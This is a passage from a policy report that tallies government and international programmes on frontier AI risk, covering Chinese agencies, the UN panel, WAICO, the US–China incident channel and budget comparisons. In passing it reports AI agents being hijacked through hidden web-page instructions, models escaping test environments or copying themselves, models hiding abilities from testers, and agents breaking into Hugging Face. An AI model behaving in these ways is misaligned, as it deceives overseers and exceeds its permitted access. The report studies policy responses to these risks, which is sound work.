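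The regulator gives less attention to biological risk. In September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, listed five security challenges from AI, as reported in Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*. She described models breaking out of their test environments as a loss-of-control risk. She also said AI had made it easier to enter fields such as biology and genetics, but the danger she saw in this was breaches of research ethics, not weapons.

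### New laws, plans and export controls

China's national plans and laws also address AI risk, though often without giving companies new duties. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership set a goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety, which it listed alongside pandemics and cybersecurity. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #23* reports that a later revision of the Cybersecurity Law mentions AI but places no new obligations on developers, and that a standard for responding to AI emergencies barely mentions frontier risks.

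Rules on AI companions took effect in July 2026. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes how the rules strengthen protections for children. They are AI safety rules in the everyday sense but have little bearing on the two risks this count covers.

China's draft export controls of October 2026 would ban the export of AI systems that are especially good at cyberattacks, escaping from test environments or copying themselves, unless the technology is already public (Colville, *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*). Officials would have to measure those abilities to apply the ban, which could create a need for government testing. But Chinese companies could still build and use such systems at home.

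The commerce ministry said the proposed export controls on AI would prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. Protecting Chinese industry is probably another motive, since the same proposal covers solar and biomedical technologies.

### A serious programme or diplomacy and censorship

People who think China has a serious programme on frontier risk can point to its increasingly specific official documents. TC260 describes particular kinds of deception and escape, and CAICT has added them to its benchmark. Agencies also reacted quickly to OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread rapidly in China in early 2026. The industry ministry issued a warning through its vulnerability database in February, and in March the national cyber emergency team explained how hidden instructions on a web page could make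 the agent leak data. TC260 then drafted a guide to using OpenClaw safely. This work was mostly on cyber risk, but it shows that the agencies have people who can analyse a new system and act on what they find.

Support also comes from the top of the government. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control". DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech notes that it contained his first known reference to loss of control of AI in particular. The *Forum* expresses less confidence that he meant "control" in the sense alignment researchers do, because Chinese officials also use the word for political control and for reliance on domestic technology.

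Sceptics see China's AI safety work as mostly diplomacy and censorship. Their best example is CnAISDA, which was built for international meetings and has no clear role in testing. Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mainly to take part in global discussions, although they believe many of the experts involved are sincerely worried about catastrophe. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Party's political goals shape the Chinese idea of safety so strongly that parts of it are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. In September 2026, for example, the state security minister included threats to the political regime among six main risks from AI (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*).

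China probably has a real programme on frontier risk, but it is weaker than its programme on content. Sceptics are right that its compulsory test before release is mainly about content, while its work on biological weapons and loss of control consists largely of guidance, research and voluntary testing. But a government that cared only about political speech would have no reason to study whether models hide their abilities from testers, and the Shanghai laboratory's tests and CAICT's benchmark seem too elaborate to be meant only to impress foreigners. Published results from CAICT's loss-of-control tests, or a strict standard for agents, would strengthen the case considerably.

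### Entering a programme of unknown size

This report lists such a programme as "size unknown", as it does the NSA's testing of frontier models, because leaving the programme out would hide work that public documents describe.

Recording an unpublished budget as zero would distort averages and rankings. Suppose five programmes have known budgets that add up to £150 million, and a sixth has no published figure. The average of the known budgets is £30 million. Entering zero for the sixth programme would lower the average to £25 million and rank that programme last, even if it were the largest. A programme with an unknown budget therefore counts towards the number of programmes but not towards the total, which makes the £150 million a minimum.

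An estimate based on other figures would be little better than an estimate of zero. Using the full budgets of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT would give a figure that is far too high, as using ETRI's would for South Korea's AI safety institute. The number of organisations involved is also misleading. OhmyNews reports that 26 helped draft the latest framework, but many may have lent only an expert or two.

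The same people can also appear in several bodies. CAICT, for example, belongs to CnAISDA, provides a vice-chair for TC260's working group and runs its own benchmark. Because of this overlap, CnAISDA gets a note instead of its own entry in the count. France's INESIA is a similar network, but its tasks include evaluating models. CnAISDA has no such task within China, so the count lists the Chinese testing programmes directly.

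| Body | Work on biological weapons or loss of control | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| CnAISDA | Discussed abroad; no clear testing role | Neither count, to avoid counting its members twice |
| Beijing-AISI | Evaluates models, but the risks covered are unclear | Narrow count, size unknown |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory's safety work | Both | Broad count, size unknown |
| BAAI's safety work | Evaluates models, but the risks covered are unclear | Broad count, size unknown |
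| CAICT's AI safety testing | Loss of control and dangerous misuse in its benchmark, only partly in its announced tests | Broad count, size unknown |
| TC260's AI safety working group | Both, in guidance that is not binding | Broad count, size unknown |
| CAC | Loss of control in its agent policy; registration mainly concerns content | Broad count for its work on agents, size unknown |

Beijing-AISI is in the narrow count because it is a dedicated institute with its own scientists and a role in the city's government. The evidence for that role is weaker than the evidence for AISI's, so the entry is provisional. The CAC's entry excludes officials who only review political content, because their work reduces neither misuse risk nor loss-of-control risk.

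## International bodies and agreements

Governments also work together on AI risk, mostly at meetings or with staff borrowed from national bodies. Few of the joint bodies have their own staff or budget. Outside the European Union, none of them can inspect a model, order a company to change it, or impose a fine.

### Standing bodies and meetings

A standing body can keep working between meetings because it has a secretariat, a permanent staff that prepares papers and follows up on decisions. A summit has only organisers from the host government, who move on to other work when it ends. Summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed the 2023 Bletchley summit, and each produced a declaration. Declarations can lead to programmes, as Bletchley's did, but this report lists those programmes under the governments that pay for them.

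Members of expert panels have other jobs, so the number of members is a poor measure of a panel's capacity. Forty experts who each gave a tenth of their time would do the work of four full-time employees. The secretariat's staff and budget are a better measure, where those figures are public.

### The network of institutes

Nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024, with the United States as its first chair.

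The network dropped "safety" from its name a year later. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) dates the announcement to 8 December 2025, shortly after the members met in San Diego. The network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took on the role of Network Coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members have since met in Seoul to continue work on a best-practice document, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

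The new name fits the network's first year of work, which was mostly on testing methods, but unlike the old name it doesn't indicate the purpose of the tests. The AI Security Institute presents shared measurement as a way to build trust and "support confident adoption" of AI, which is as much a commercial aim as a protective one.

In a joint test, one or two institutes choose the models and write common instructions. The others run the same test, often in their own languages, and everyone compares results. Singapore's institute led one such exercise, which the participants reported in 2025. They tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round the models' safeguards. Both a language model and human reviewers graded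 the answers.

The safeguards varied by language and type of harm, and tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. The automated grader was more reliable in some languages than in others, so an institute that relied on it alone could wrongly judge a model safe because of a grading error. If the participants spread the prompts evenly, each language had only about 120 prompts for each type of harm, which is too few to be sure that a gap of a few percentage points is real.

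Both models were open-weight, so the exercise needed no special access. It did not test for loss of control or help with biological weapons. It was mainly useful for showing the institutes where their methods gave different results. A later exercise tested agents for fraud, cyberattacks and leaking sensitive information.

The network has no known budget of its own. When it launched, governments and private donors made separate pledges totalling more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content. Members supply the people for joint tests. The network therefore does not appear in either count.

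### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley commissioned a regular review of the science, now called the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contribute. The European Union, the OECD, the United Nations and over 30 countries nominate members of an advisory panel, which comments on drafts, but the chair and the writers decide what goes in.

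AISI hosts the report's secretariat, so the British government pays for it. The secretariat belongs in a note under AISI, because AISI's £66 million a year probably already covers it.

The second full edition of the International AI Safety Report appeared in February 2026, before the New Delhi summit. It covers what general-purpose AI can do, the risks it creates and how to manage them. The report groups these risks into malicious use, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons; malfunctions, including loss of control; and wider effects on society, such as lost jobs. It also warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

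The report reviews existing research and includes no testing of its own. Because it is yearly, it also goes out of date quickly. The 2026 edition, for example, came out five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Even so, it gives governments without a testing institute an account of the evidence, and no single company or country wrote that account.

### The UN panel and dialogue

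The UN General Assembly created two more bodies in a resolution of 26 August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments and others discuss how to respond. Both deal only with non-military AI. According to the United Nations, governments had agreed in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement, to create the panel.

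The panel has 40 members from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations. Their term runs from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, and the panel must report every year, according to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington. The General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to two, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). China and Russia voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. Two of the members are American, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*.

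The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report* in July. It describes the report as an assessment of AI's "opportunities, risks and impacts" (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), a much wider subject than the dangers of frontier models. The panel's 40 members, who have other jobs, also had only four months to agree on the state of the science. According to the United Nations, the panel plans to add short papers on particular themes, and more than 30 members were due to attend the dialogue's first full meeting in Geneva in July. The dialogue is due to meet again in New York in 2027. It can publish a summary of what participants said but cannot make rules.

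Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* argues that neither the panel's preliminary report nor its organising documents explain how it will stay independent of the AI industry or governments. Member states appoint the experts from the Secretary-General's shortlist, and the panel must deliver its reports in time for the dialogue, a political meeting whose dates it does not choose.

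The objection about industry is easier to address. Published declarations of interest, and rules on when a member must stay out of a discussion, would help considerably. Governments' role is harder to reduce because the panel's authority also comes from it. Oweke writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the panel could be valuable in giving governments a common body of evidence, provided that it can balance independence and expertise with political legitimacy. A panel that governments had no part in choosing might be more independent, but they could ignore it more easily.

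The General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support both bodies from the UN's existing resources, so there is no separate appropriation for them. The broad count includes them together as one programme of unknown size. The panel's 40 members appear only in a note, as do the 60 experts who advise the European Commission.

### The OECD and the G7

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, has permanent AI staff who maintain a set of principles for governments, compare national policies and run a monitor of AI incidents. The monitor draws on news reports, so it misses incidents that companies and governments do not disclose. In 2024 the OECD combined its work with that of the Global Partnership on AI, another group of governments, so a list that still shows the two separately counts some work twice.

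In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for companies developing advanced AI. The G7 has no secretariat, and since 2025 the OECD has run a reporting framework for the code. Companies answer questions on subjects such as how they identify risks, protect their models and handle incidents. The OECD publishes the answers so readers can compare them, but nobody inspects the models to check the companies' claims. About 20 organisations took part in the first round.

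The OECD's work on AI risk belongs in the broad count, but its size is unknown. The G7 framework doesn't need a separate entry because OECD staff run it.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will be based, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). By August it had 38 founding states, none of them in the G7 or the European Union.

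Safety is one of WAICO's stated aims, but most of its planned work concerns access to AI. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists its main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. Shared standards could cover the testing of dangerous models or simply make it easier to sell Chinese products abroad.

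Under the WAICO agreement, as Anna Sytnik (2026) describes it in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, each member has one vote on a council, which decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. The only other permanent body is a secretariat. WAICO deals only with civilian AI, and members settle disputes by consultation, with no compulsory arbitration. Sytnik points out that equal votes do not give members equal influence over the proposals they vote on. WAICO intends to help set technical standards but has no permanent, independent body of technical experts, so smaller members may have to depend on the expertise of China and its companies.

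The organisation's money will come from annual dues, joint projects and voluntary gifts, including from companies. According to Sytnik, the agreement doesn't limit how much of the funding can come from one donor or require a public register of donations. An AI company could therefore become a large funder of a body that writes standards for its products. The council would have to approve the gift, but outsiders might never learn of it.

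It is unclear how far the organisation exists yet. China was the first country to ratify the agreement, as La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* reported in November. The Russian business site Klerk.ru reports that the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian government's decree accepting it, so the date may apply only to Russia.

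WAICO delegates have held a first summit in Beijing. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that Iran's representatives used the summit to propose a department on AI ethics and to call for action against military uses of AI, which are outside WAICO's remit. The summit is not evidence that the secretariat has staff, and no budget is known. Neither count for December 2026 includes WAICO.

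### The US–China channel on AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical apart from the name of the technology. The White House wrote of "SI incidents" and the Chinese government of "AI incidents", and neither defined what counts as an incident.

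The US-China alert channel had no announced start date by mid-November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments would use it to warn each other promptly of serious incidents involving either country's models, and would also exchange methods for testing models before release. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (17 November 2026), he did not explain how the alerts would work, and public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

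President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen that week. Afterwards, Bessent announced a different understanding, that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not take major military action by itself. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* mentions the dialogue Bessent had set up with Vice Premier He Lifeng, but does not indicate that the incident channel had opened.

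Even the military understanding is only oral so far. It did not appear in any of the written statements released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained by 28 November how it would work. As of December, the channel is therefore an agreement with no known staff, budget or procedure, and neither count includes it.

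In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said the US and China would each first need a domestic system that requires large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He expected the channel to need some dedicated technical staff, perhaps in the existing safety institutes. He thought a likely trigger for using it would be an AI agent that gained unauthorised access to websites in either country.

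The domestic systems matter most because a government cannot pass on a warning it has not received. A direct line from Washington to Canberra would not have helped Australia learn of the Medicare breach sooner if the US government did not know about it either.

The other difficulty is secrecy, because an alert might reveal what a country's best model can do or which of its networks are weak. Triolo thought the channel could be useful when tension is high, but that its survival would depend on how the two sides protected such information. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubted that the relationship could support much more than September's limited results, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. He still thought talking could help both governments understand the risks.

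### National staff and money counted twice

International bodies borrow many of their staff from governments, so adding them to a list of national programmes can raise the total headcount without adding any people. For example, if each of the network's ten members assigned three employees to a joint test, the network could accurately report a team of 30. If the members' institutes already included those employees in their own figures, a separate entry for the network would count all 30 twice.

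Money can also be counted twice. South Korea's share of the $11 million announced at the network's launch is Korean public spending, so it belongs under South Korea. Adding the full $11 million to the national budgets would count that share again and include private donations. Dues also appear twice, as spending in a government's accounts and as income in the organisation's.

Staff on full-time loan to an international secretariat count towards its headcount, under the rule for secondees, and should be subtracted from their home institute's. An AISI employee who spends two weeks on a joint test still counts towards AISI's headcount. Dues count once, under the organisation that spends them, provided that the national entry leaves them out.

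| Body or agreement | Staff and money | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Network of institutes | Supplied by its members | Neither count |
| International AI Safety Report | Secretariat at AISI | Note under AISI |
| UN panel and dialogue | UN's existing resources; no separate figure | Broad count, size unknown |
| OECD work on AI risk, including the G7 framework | Permanent staff; no separate figure | Broad count, size unknown |
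| World AI Cooperation Organization | Dues and gifts planned; no figure | Neither count |
| US–China incident channel | None announced | Neither count |

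## The programmes on one scale

To compare the programmes, this section gives their budgets in US dollars and, where possible, for one year. It converts pounds at $1.34, the rate Hürriyet Daily News used when it converted £120 million into $161 million in October 2026. It converts yen at 200 to the pound, as the Japanese Cabinet Office did in its own comparison. It values the Canadian and Australian dollars at about 70 US cents each; a difference of five cents would change neither entry by more than $1.5 million.

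The table uses £60 million for Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute gives its funding as £66 million per financial year, but that was its allocation for 2025–26. In its research and development plans, DSIT (2025) allocated £60 million for 2026–27 and for each of the next three years, which makes up the £240 million. DSIT called its figures a guide, because it can move money between years, and it published them before ministers took AISI out of the department.

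In the table, "confidence" refers to the figures, and "total" marks a sum for which the government has given no period.

| Body | Count | Type | Annual money | In US dollars | Staff | Power to compel | Date of figures | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, Britain | Narrow | Testing, grants | £60m | $80m | 100+ technical; about 250 in all | No | 2026–27; all staff, August 2025 | High |
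| CAISSI, United States | Narrow | Testing, standards | $11.0m | $11.0m | About 30, estimated | No | Fiscal 2026 | High for money, low for staff |
| AI Office's safety unit, EU | Narrow | Regulator | Unknown beyond pay | $2.2m–$4.8m in pay | About 40 | Yes | 2026 | Low for money, high for staff |
| J-AISI, Japan | Narrow | Guidance, testing tools | Up to ¥8.8bn, one-off | Up to $59m | About 30, a third with other posts | No | Fiscal 2025; staff, early 2026 | Medium |
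| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Narrow | Research | C$10m, average | $7m | Unknown | No | 2024 | Medium |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | Narrow | Testing, advice | A$30m total | $21m total | Unknown | No | November 2025 | Low |
| South Korean AI Safety Institute | Narrow | Testing, research | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No | None | None |
| Singapore's AI Safety Institute | Narrow | Testing, research | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No | None | None |
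| INESIA, France | Narrow | Testing | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No | None | None |
| Beijing-AISI, China | Narrow | Testing, research | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None known | None | None |
| NIST's other AI work, United States | Broad | Measurement | $45.0m, upper limit | $45.0m | About 50, by subtraction | No | Fiscal 2026 | Medium |
| National Cyber Shield, Britain | Broad | Cyber defence | £60m total | $80m total | Unknown | None known | October 2026 | Medium |
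| Biological surveillance and countermeasures, Britain | Broad | Biological defence | £65m total, upper limit | $87m total | Unknown | None known | October 2026 | Low |
| Fund for new ways of checking AI, Britain | Broad | Research funder | £11m total | $15m total | Unknown | No | January 2026 | Medium |
| AI Office's compliance unit, EU | Broad | Regulator | Unknown | Unknown | About 30 | Yes | 2026 | High for staff |
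| Safeguarded AI; Centre for AI Measurement, Britain | Broad | Research | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No | None | None |
| NSA-led model testing; Treasury clearinghouse, United States | Broad | Security | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None over access to models | None | None |
| Two German agencies; AESIA, Spain | Broad | Mostly product regulators | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Some, over AI products | None | None |
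| India's institute and university projects | Broad | Research funder | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No | None | None |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, BAAI, CAICT and TC260's working group, China | Broad | Testing, standards | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No | None | None |
| CAC's work on agents, China | Broad | Regulator | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | None | None |
| UN panel and dialogue; OECD | Broad | International | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No | None | None |

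The table covers 30 programmes, ten in the narrow count and 20 only in the broad count. Twenty of the 30 have no usable funding figure. All the figures come from rich democracies with open budgets, so the table is a better guide to what those governments spend than to how they rank against China.

### The British and American institutes

AP puts the American centre's budget at about an eighth of AISI's, while Transformer says AISI has almost six times the centre's funding. The ratios differ because they use different funding figures. The figures for AISI are £66 million and £60 million, or $88.4 million and $80.4 million at $1.34 to the pound. Those for the American centre are $10 million, $11.0 million and, with the federal loan, about $15 million.

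| AISI's budget | Divided by $10m | Divided by $11.0m | Divided by $15m |
|---|---|---|---|
| £66m (2025–26) | 8.8 | 8.0 | 5.9 |
| £60m (2026–27) | 8.0 | 7.3 | 5.4 |

AP's ratio fits £60 million against $10 million, and Transformer's fits £66 million against $15 million.

The newest official figures, £60 million and $11.0 million, give a ratio of 7.3. They do not cover quite the same months, because the American fiscal year 2026 ran from October to September and so covered half of each of two British years. The average of the figures for those two years, £66 million and £60 million, is £63 million, or $84.4 million, which is 7.7 times the centre's budget. The figures are only precise enough to put the ratio at roughly seven to eight. The exchange rate matters less than the choice of year. At $1.25 to the pound the ratio would be 6.8, and at $1.40 it would be 7.6.

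AISI also has about eight times as many staff as the centre, roughly 250 people against an estimated 30. Funding per employee is therefore similar, at around $320,000 in Britain and $370,000 in the United States. Cheaper British labour explains little of the difference in staff numbers, since AISI's pay ceiling below senior leadership, £145,000 ($194,000), is higher than the top salary in NIST's plan for expanding the centre.

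The ratio compares two institutes and is a poor guide to how the two governments compare. If the American figure covered all of NIST's AI work, $56.0 million, AISI's budget would be only 1.4 times as large, and the American figure would still exclude the NSA's testing.

HM Treasury did not say which years the extra £120 million for AISI covers, and the period makes a large difference to the annual figure. The next table adds the money to the planned £60 million a year and compares the result with the centre's present budget and the $27 million the administration has requested.

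| Period for the £120m | AISI's annual budget | In US dollars | Times $11.0m | Times $27m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra money | £60m | $80m | 7.3 | 3.0 |
| One year | £180m | $241m | 21.9 | 8.9 |
| Two years | £120m | $161m | 14.6 | 6.0 |
| Three years | £100m | $134m | 12.2 | 5.0 |
| Four years | £90m | $121m | 11.0 | 4.5 |

The money is most naturally read as covering three years, since funding from an autumn Budget would normally start the following April and AISI's existing allocation ends in March 2030. Spending it all in one year would mean tripling an institute that already finds specialists hard to recruit. AISI would grow on any of these readings, whereas DSIT had described the £60 million a year, which was 9% less in cash terms than the year before, as enough to maintain current operations.

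An opinion piece in Mint calls AISI the world's best-funded agency for testing the most advanced models. This is true among institutes whose budgets are known. Japan's institute comes closest, with a one-off sum of up to $59 million.

### Totals for the two counts

The totals depend on how we treat money with no clear annual rate. The lower end of each range includes only sums with a clear annual rate, such as Canada's average and the pay of the EU's safety unit. The upper end also includes every one-off or undated sum in the table, as if governments spent all of it in a single year. Neither end includes AISI's extra £120 million.

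| Count | Programmes | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 10 | About $100m | About $185m |
| Broad, including the narrow count | 30 | About $145m | About $410m |

Britain accounts for four-fifths of the lower narrow total. Japan's $59 million makes up over 70% of the difference between the lower and upper totals, and Australia's undated A$30 million makes up most of the rest.

Four of the ten narrow programmes have unknown budgets, so they add nothing to either end of the range. If each had as much as Canada's institute, they would add $28 million in total. If Beijing-AISI alone were as large as AISI, it would add $80 million. The upper end is therefore a generous estimate for only the six programmes with figures, and the true total could be higher.

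The two British Budget items, the Cyber Shield and the biological defence money, make the largest difference in the broad count. They total $168 million, all of it undated.

Professional Security's *Budget comments* reports £154 million for cyber defences. Koopman (2026), in the City AM newspaper article *Budget 2026*, lists the Cyber Shield, the vulnerability centre and, as the rest of that sum, £24 million for cyber security in hospitals, schools and other public services. The broad count excludes the £24 million because she does not link it to attacks that use AI.

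Koopman also lists £40 million for the National Agentic Security Unit, which is to monitor rogue agents and respond to incidents. The upper end of the broad count would be about $850 million if the unit, the vulnerability centre and the AI Biosecurity Lab all opened and the government spent their money, along with AISI's £120 million, in the same year as everything else in the table. No government has announced plans to spend all of this in one year, but adding up the headline amounts would give a figure of that size.

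The four narrow programmes with usable staff numbers have about 350 people in total, about 250 of them at AISI. Without AISI's non-technical staff, the total is about 200. Some of these people are part-time, and the other six programmes have no current staff figure.

### Comparisons with other spending

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of sensitive technology, is in the same American department as the testing centre. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $414.2 million for the bureau, nearly 38 times the testing centre's budget and more than twice the upper end of the narrow count. The money has not yet been appropriated. The figure shows how much a licensing authority can cost to run, but the bureau handles many technologies besides AI, and it has to process applications and pursue violators. A testing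 institute chooses which models to examine and issues no licences, so it could do its job well on much less.

Britain's National Measurement System is a closer comparison, because it funds the science behind accurate measurement and does not license frontier developers. DSIT planned to give it £131 million in 2026–27, a little over twice AISI's budget. AISI's budget for testing advanced AI is a substantial commitment to one technology, given that measurement science serves the whole economy. But measurement is a mature field with established units and instruments, while AISI must often invent its tests.

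The same plans give the Met Office, the national weather service, £327 million for 2026–27, more than five times AISI's allocation. The Met Office's allocation rises by £129 million the following year, which DSIT attributes to a supercomputer payment. That one-year increase exceeds AISI's entire extra £120 million. Other budgets fund the public computers AISI uses.

According to AP, the US road safety agency crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national standards. Crash tests follow an agreed procedure, but there is no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher quoted by AP, gives the example of an agent that books a flight. Checking only that the booking is correct can miss a serious mistake made along the way, so the tester has to examine every step. A budget that would cover many crash tests may therefore cover few thorough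 tests of agents, and dividing an institute's budget by the number of models it has tested would be a poor measure of value.

Spending on safety can also be compared with the same government's spending on promoting AI. In the 2025 Spending Review, the British government allotted up to £500 million to a Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies, according to Civil Service World. That was about twice AISI's £240 million. The amounts were much closer in the October 2026 Budget, at £140 million for Sovereign AI and £120 million for AISI. Some of the Sovereign AI money buys stakes in companies, so the Treasury may recover it, but it will not recover what AISI spends. Both programmes are small compared with DSIT's research budget of £58.5 billion over four years, of which AISI's original allocation is 0.4%.

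Private money is harder to compare. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the Alignment Project's £27 million, but the share from philanthropies is unpublished. The model credits for the AI Biosecurity Lab have a face value of up to £200 million, more than three years of AISI's planned budget. They probably cost the companies less than that, since a company can supply its own model for the cost of running it.

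## Is it true that no major government is working on the threat?

Taken literally, the claim is false. Britain, the United States, the European Union and China all have public programmes on the risks of advanced AI. But the people most worried about those risks usually make weaker claims, some of which are much easier to defend.

### Who has said it, and when

Complaints about government inaction are older than the institutes. In *Why don't governments seem to mind*, Gooen (2021) was "fairly sure" that the public and governments showed very little concern about companies that openly planned to build AGI, though he said he was no expert on policy. On 29 March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone, wrote in TIME: "There is no plan." The same day, in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, Aschenbrenner (2023) argued that far fewer people were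 working on alignment than outsiders assumed, though he was writing about the whole research field, not about governments.

Britain announced its taskforce 26 days later, so neither essay is evidence about the programmes that exist now. In September 2023, when the taskforce existed but the institutes did not, the computer scientist Stuart Russell described officials as "running around like headless chickens", according to Fortune (2023).

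Later critics mostly complain that governments are doing too little. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website for a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, states that governments had by August 2025 "yet to muster anything approaching a serious response". *What is AI Extinction Risk?*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, states that most politicians are "neither aware of nor preparing for the consequences". An undated flyer from another campaign group, PauseAI, reads, "No one has a serious plan to safeguard humanity". The size of AISI's budget does not refute any of these claims, because they depend on what counts as serious or on what most politicians do.

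*An AI Threat Looms and We Are Not Prepared* (2026), an opinion article in The Progressive, has the most absolute wording. It says of AI catastrophes that "no government body has the power to do anything about them". That is a claim about power, not about whether anyone is working on the problem. None of these critics says outright that no major government is working on the threat, though others may have said so less formally.

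The claim could mean any of four things, each of which needs different evidence: that no major government has a dedicated programme, that none works on loss of control as opposed to misuse, that none spends in proportion to the danger, or that none has both the power and the intention to stop a dangerous system.

### Whether any major government has a dedicated programme

This version of the claim is false if even one major government has a public unit with a mandate on advanced AI and its own staff or money. Britain has AISI. Even if Britain doesn't count as a major government, the United States has a testing centre and the EU's AI Office has a safety unit.

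The claim is closer to the truth for some individual countries, such as India and Brazil, which have no entry in the narrow count.

### Whether any of them works on loss of control

This version is false if even one major government publishes or funds work on loss of control. The table gives one piece of evidence for each main body.

| Body | Work on loss of control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, Britain | Yes | Runs the Alignment Project |
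| ARIA, Britain | Yes | Funds research on mathematical guarantees of AI behaviour |
| CAISSI, United States | Yes, but little in public | Issued practices in October 2026 for agents that undermine controls |
| NSA-led testing, United States | None known | Its benchmark measures skill at cyberattacks |
| AI Office, EU | Yes | Invited bids in 2025 for technical help that covers loss of control |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Yes | Announced the Alignment Project together with AISI |
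| Australian AI Safety Institute | Yes | Backs the Alignment Project |
| J-AISI, Japan | Unclear | Plans to evaluate frontier models for misuse |
| South Korean AI Safety Institute | Unclear | Has presented attempts to break models' safeguards |
| Singapore's AI Safety Institute | Unclear | Led joint tests of safeguards in ten languages |
| INESIA, France | Unclear | Has a mandate on systemic risks to national security |
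| Shanghai AI Laboratory, China | Yes | Includes loss of control in its framework for frontier risks |
| CAICT, China | Yes, in its benchmark | Added a category that includes deception and loss of control |

"Unclear" is not a polite word for "no", since an institute may do such research without publishing it.

This version of the claim is false for all four of the largest players, though the evidence is strongest for Britain, which pays scientists to work on the problem. The American practices mostly cover what companies should do after an incident, not research on how to prevent one. Chinese state bodies have defined the risk and, in Shanghai, tested for it, but few of the results are public.

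Loss of control is not particularly neglected in written policies either. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, a study posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, scores prominent AI policies, including companies' own, on how well they cover various risks. Alignment and control had the highest average of the eight categories, but it was only 1.04 on a scale where 3 means a provision with enforcement. Long-term and existential risks averaged 0.67. Only 2% of all scores were 3s, and nearly all of those went to two EU laws, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act.

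Summit statements are a poor guide to what governments work on. *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, by TheZvi, collects complaints that the statement from the 2025 Paris summit avoided loss of control and biological weapons altogether. Some of those critics praised Britain and the United States for refusing to sign. AISI still continued its research on loss of control.

A deeper objection is that this work may be of the wrong kind. Bilge (2026) argues in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* that a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability or goal but can't show that it lacks one, particularly now that models often recognise tests. Testing also means running the model, and a capable enough agent may break out during the test. He concludes that nobody can rely on testing to prevent the worst risks. That seems right about testing alone, but it is a weaker objection to alignment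 research, and a test that finds something dangerous still gives a government a reason to act.

### Whether the spending is in proportion to the danger

A budget figure alone is not enough to judge whether a government's response is "in proportion" to the threat, because that also depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how much spending can reduce that likelihood.

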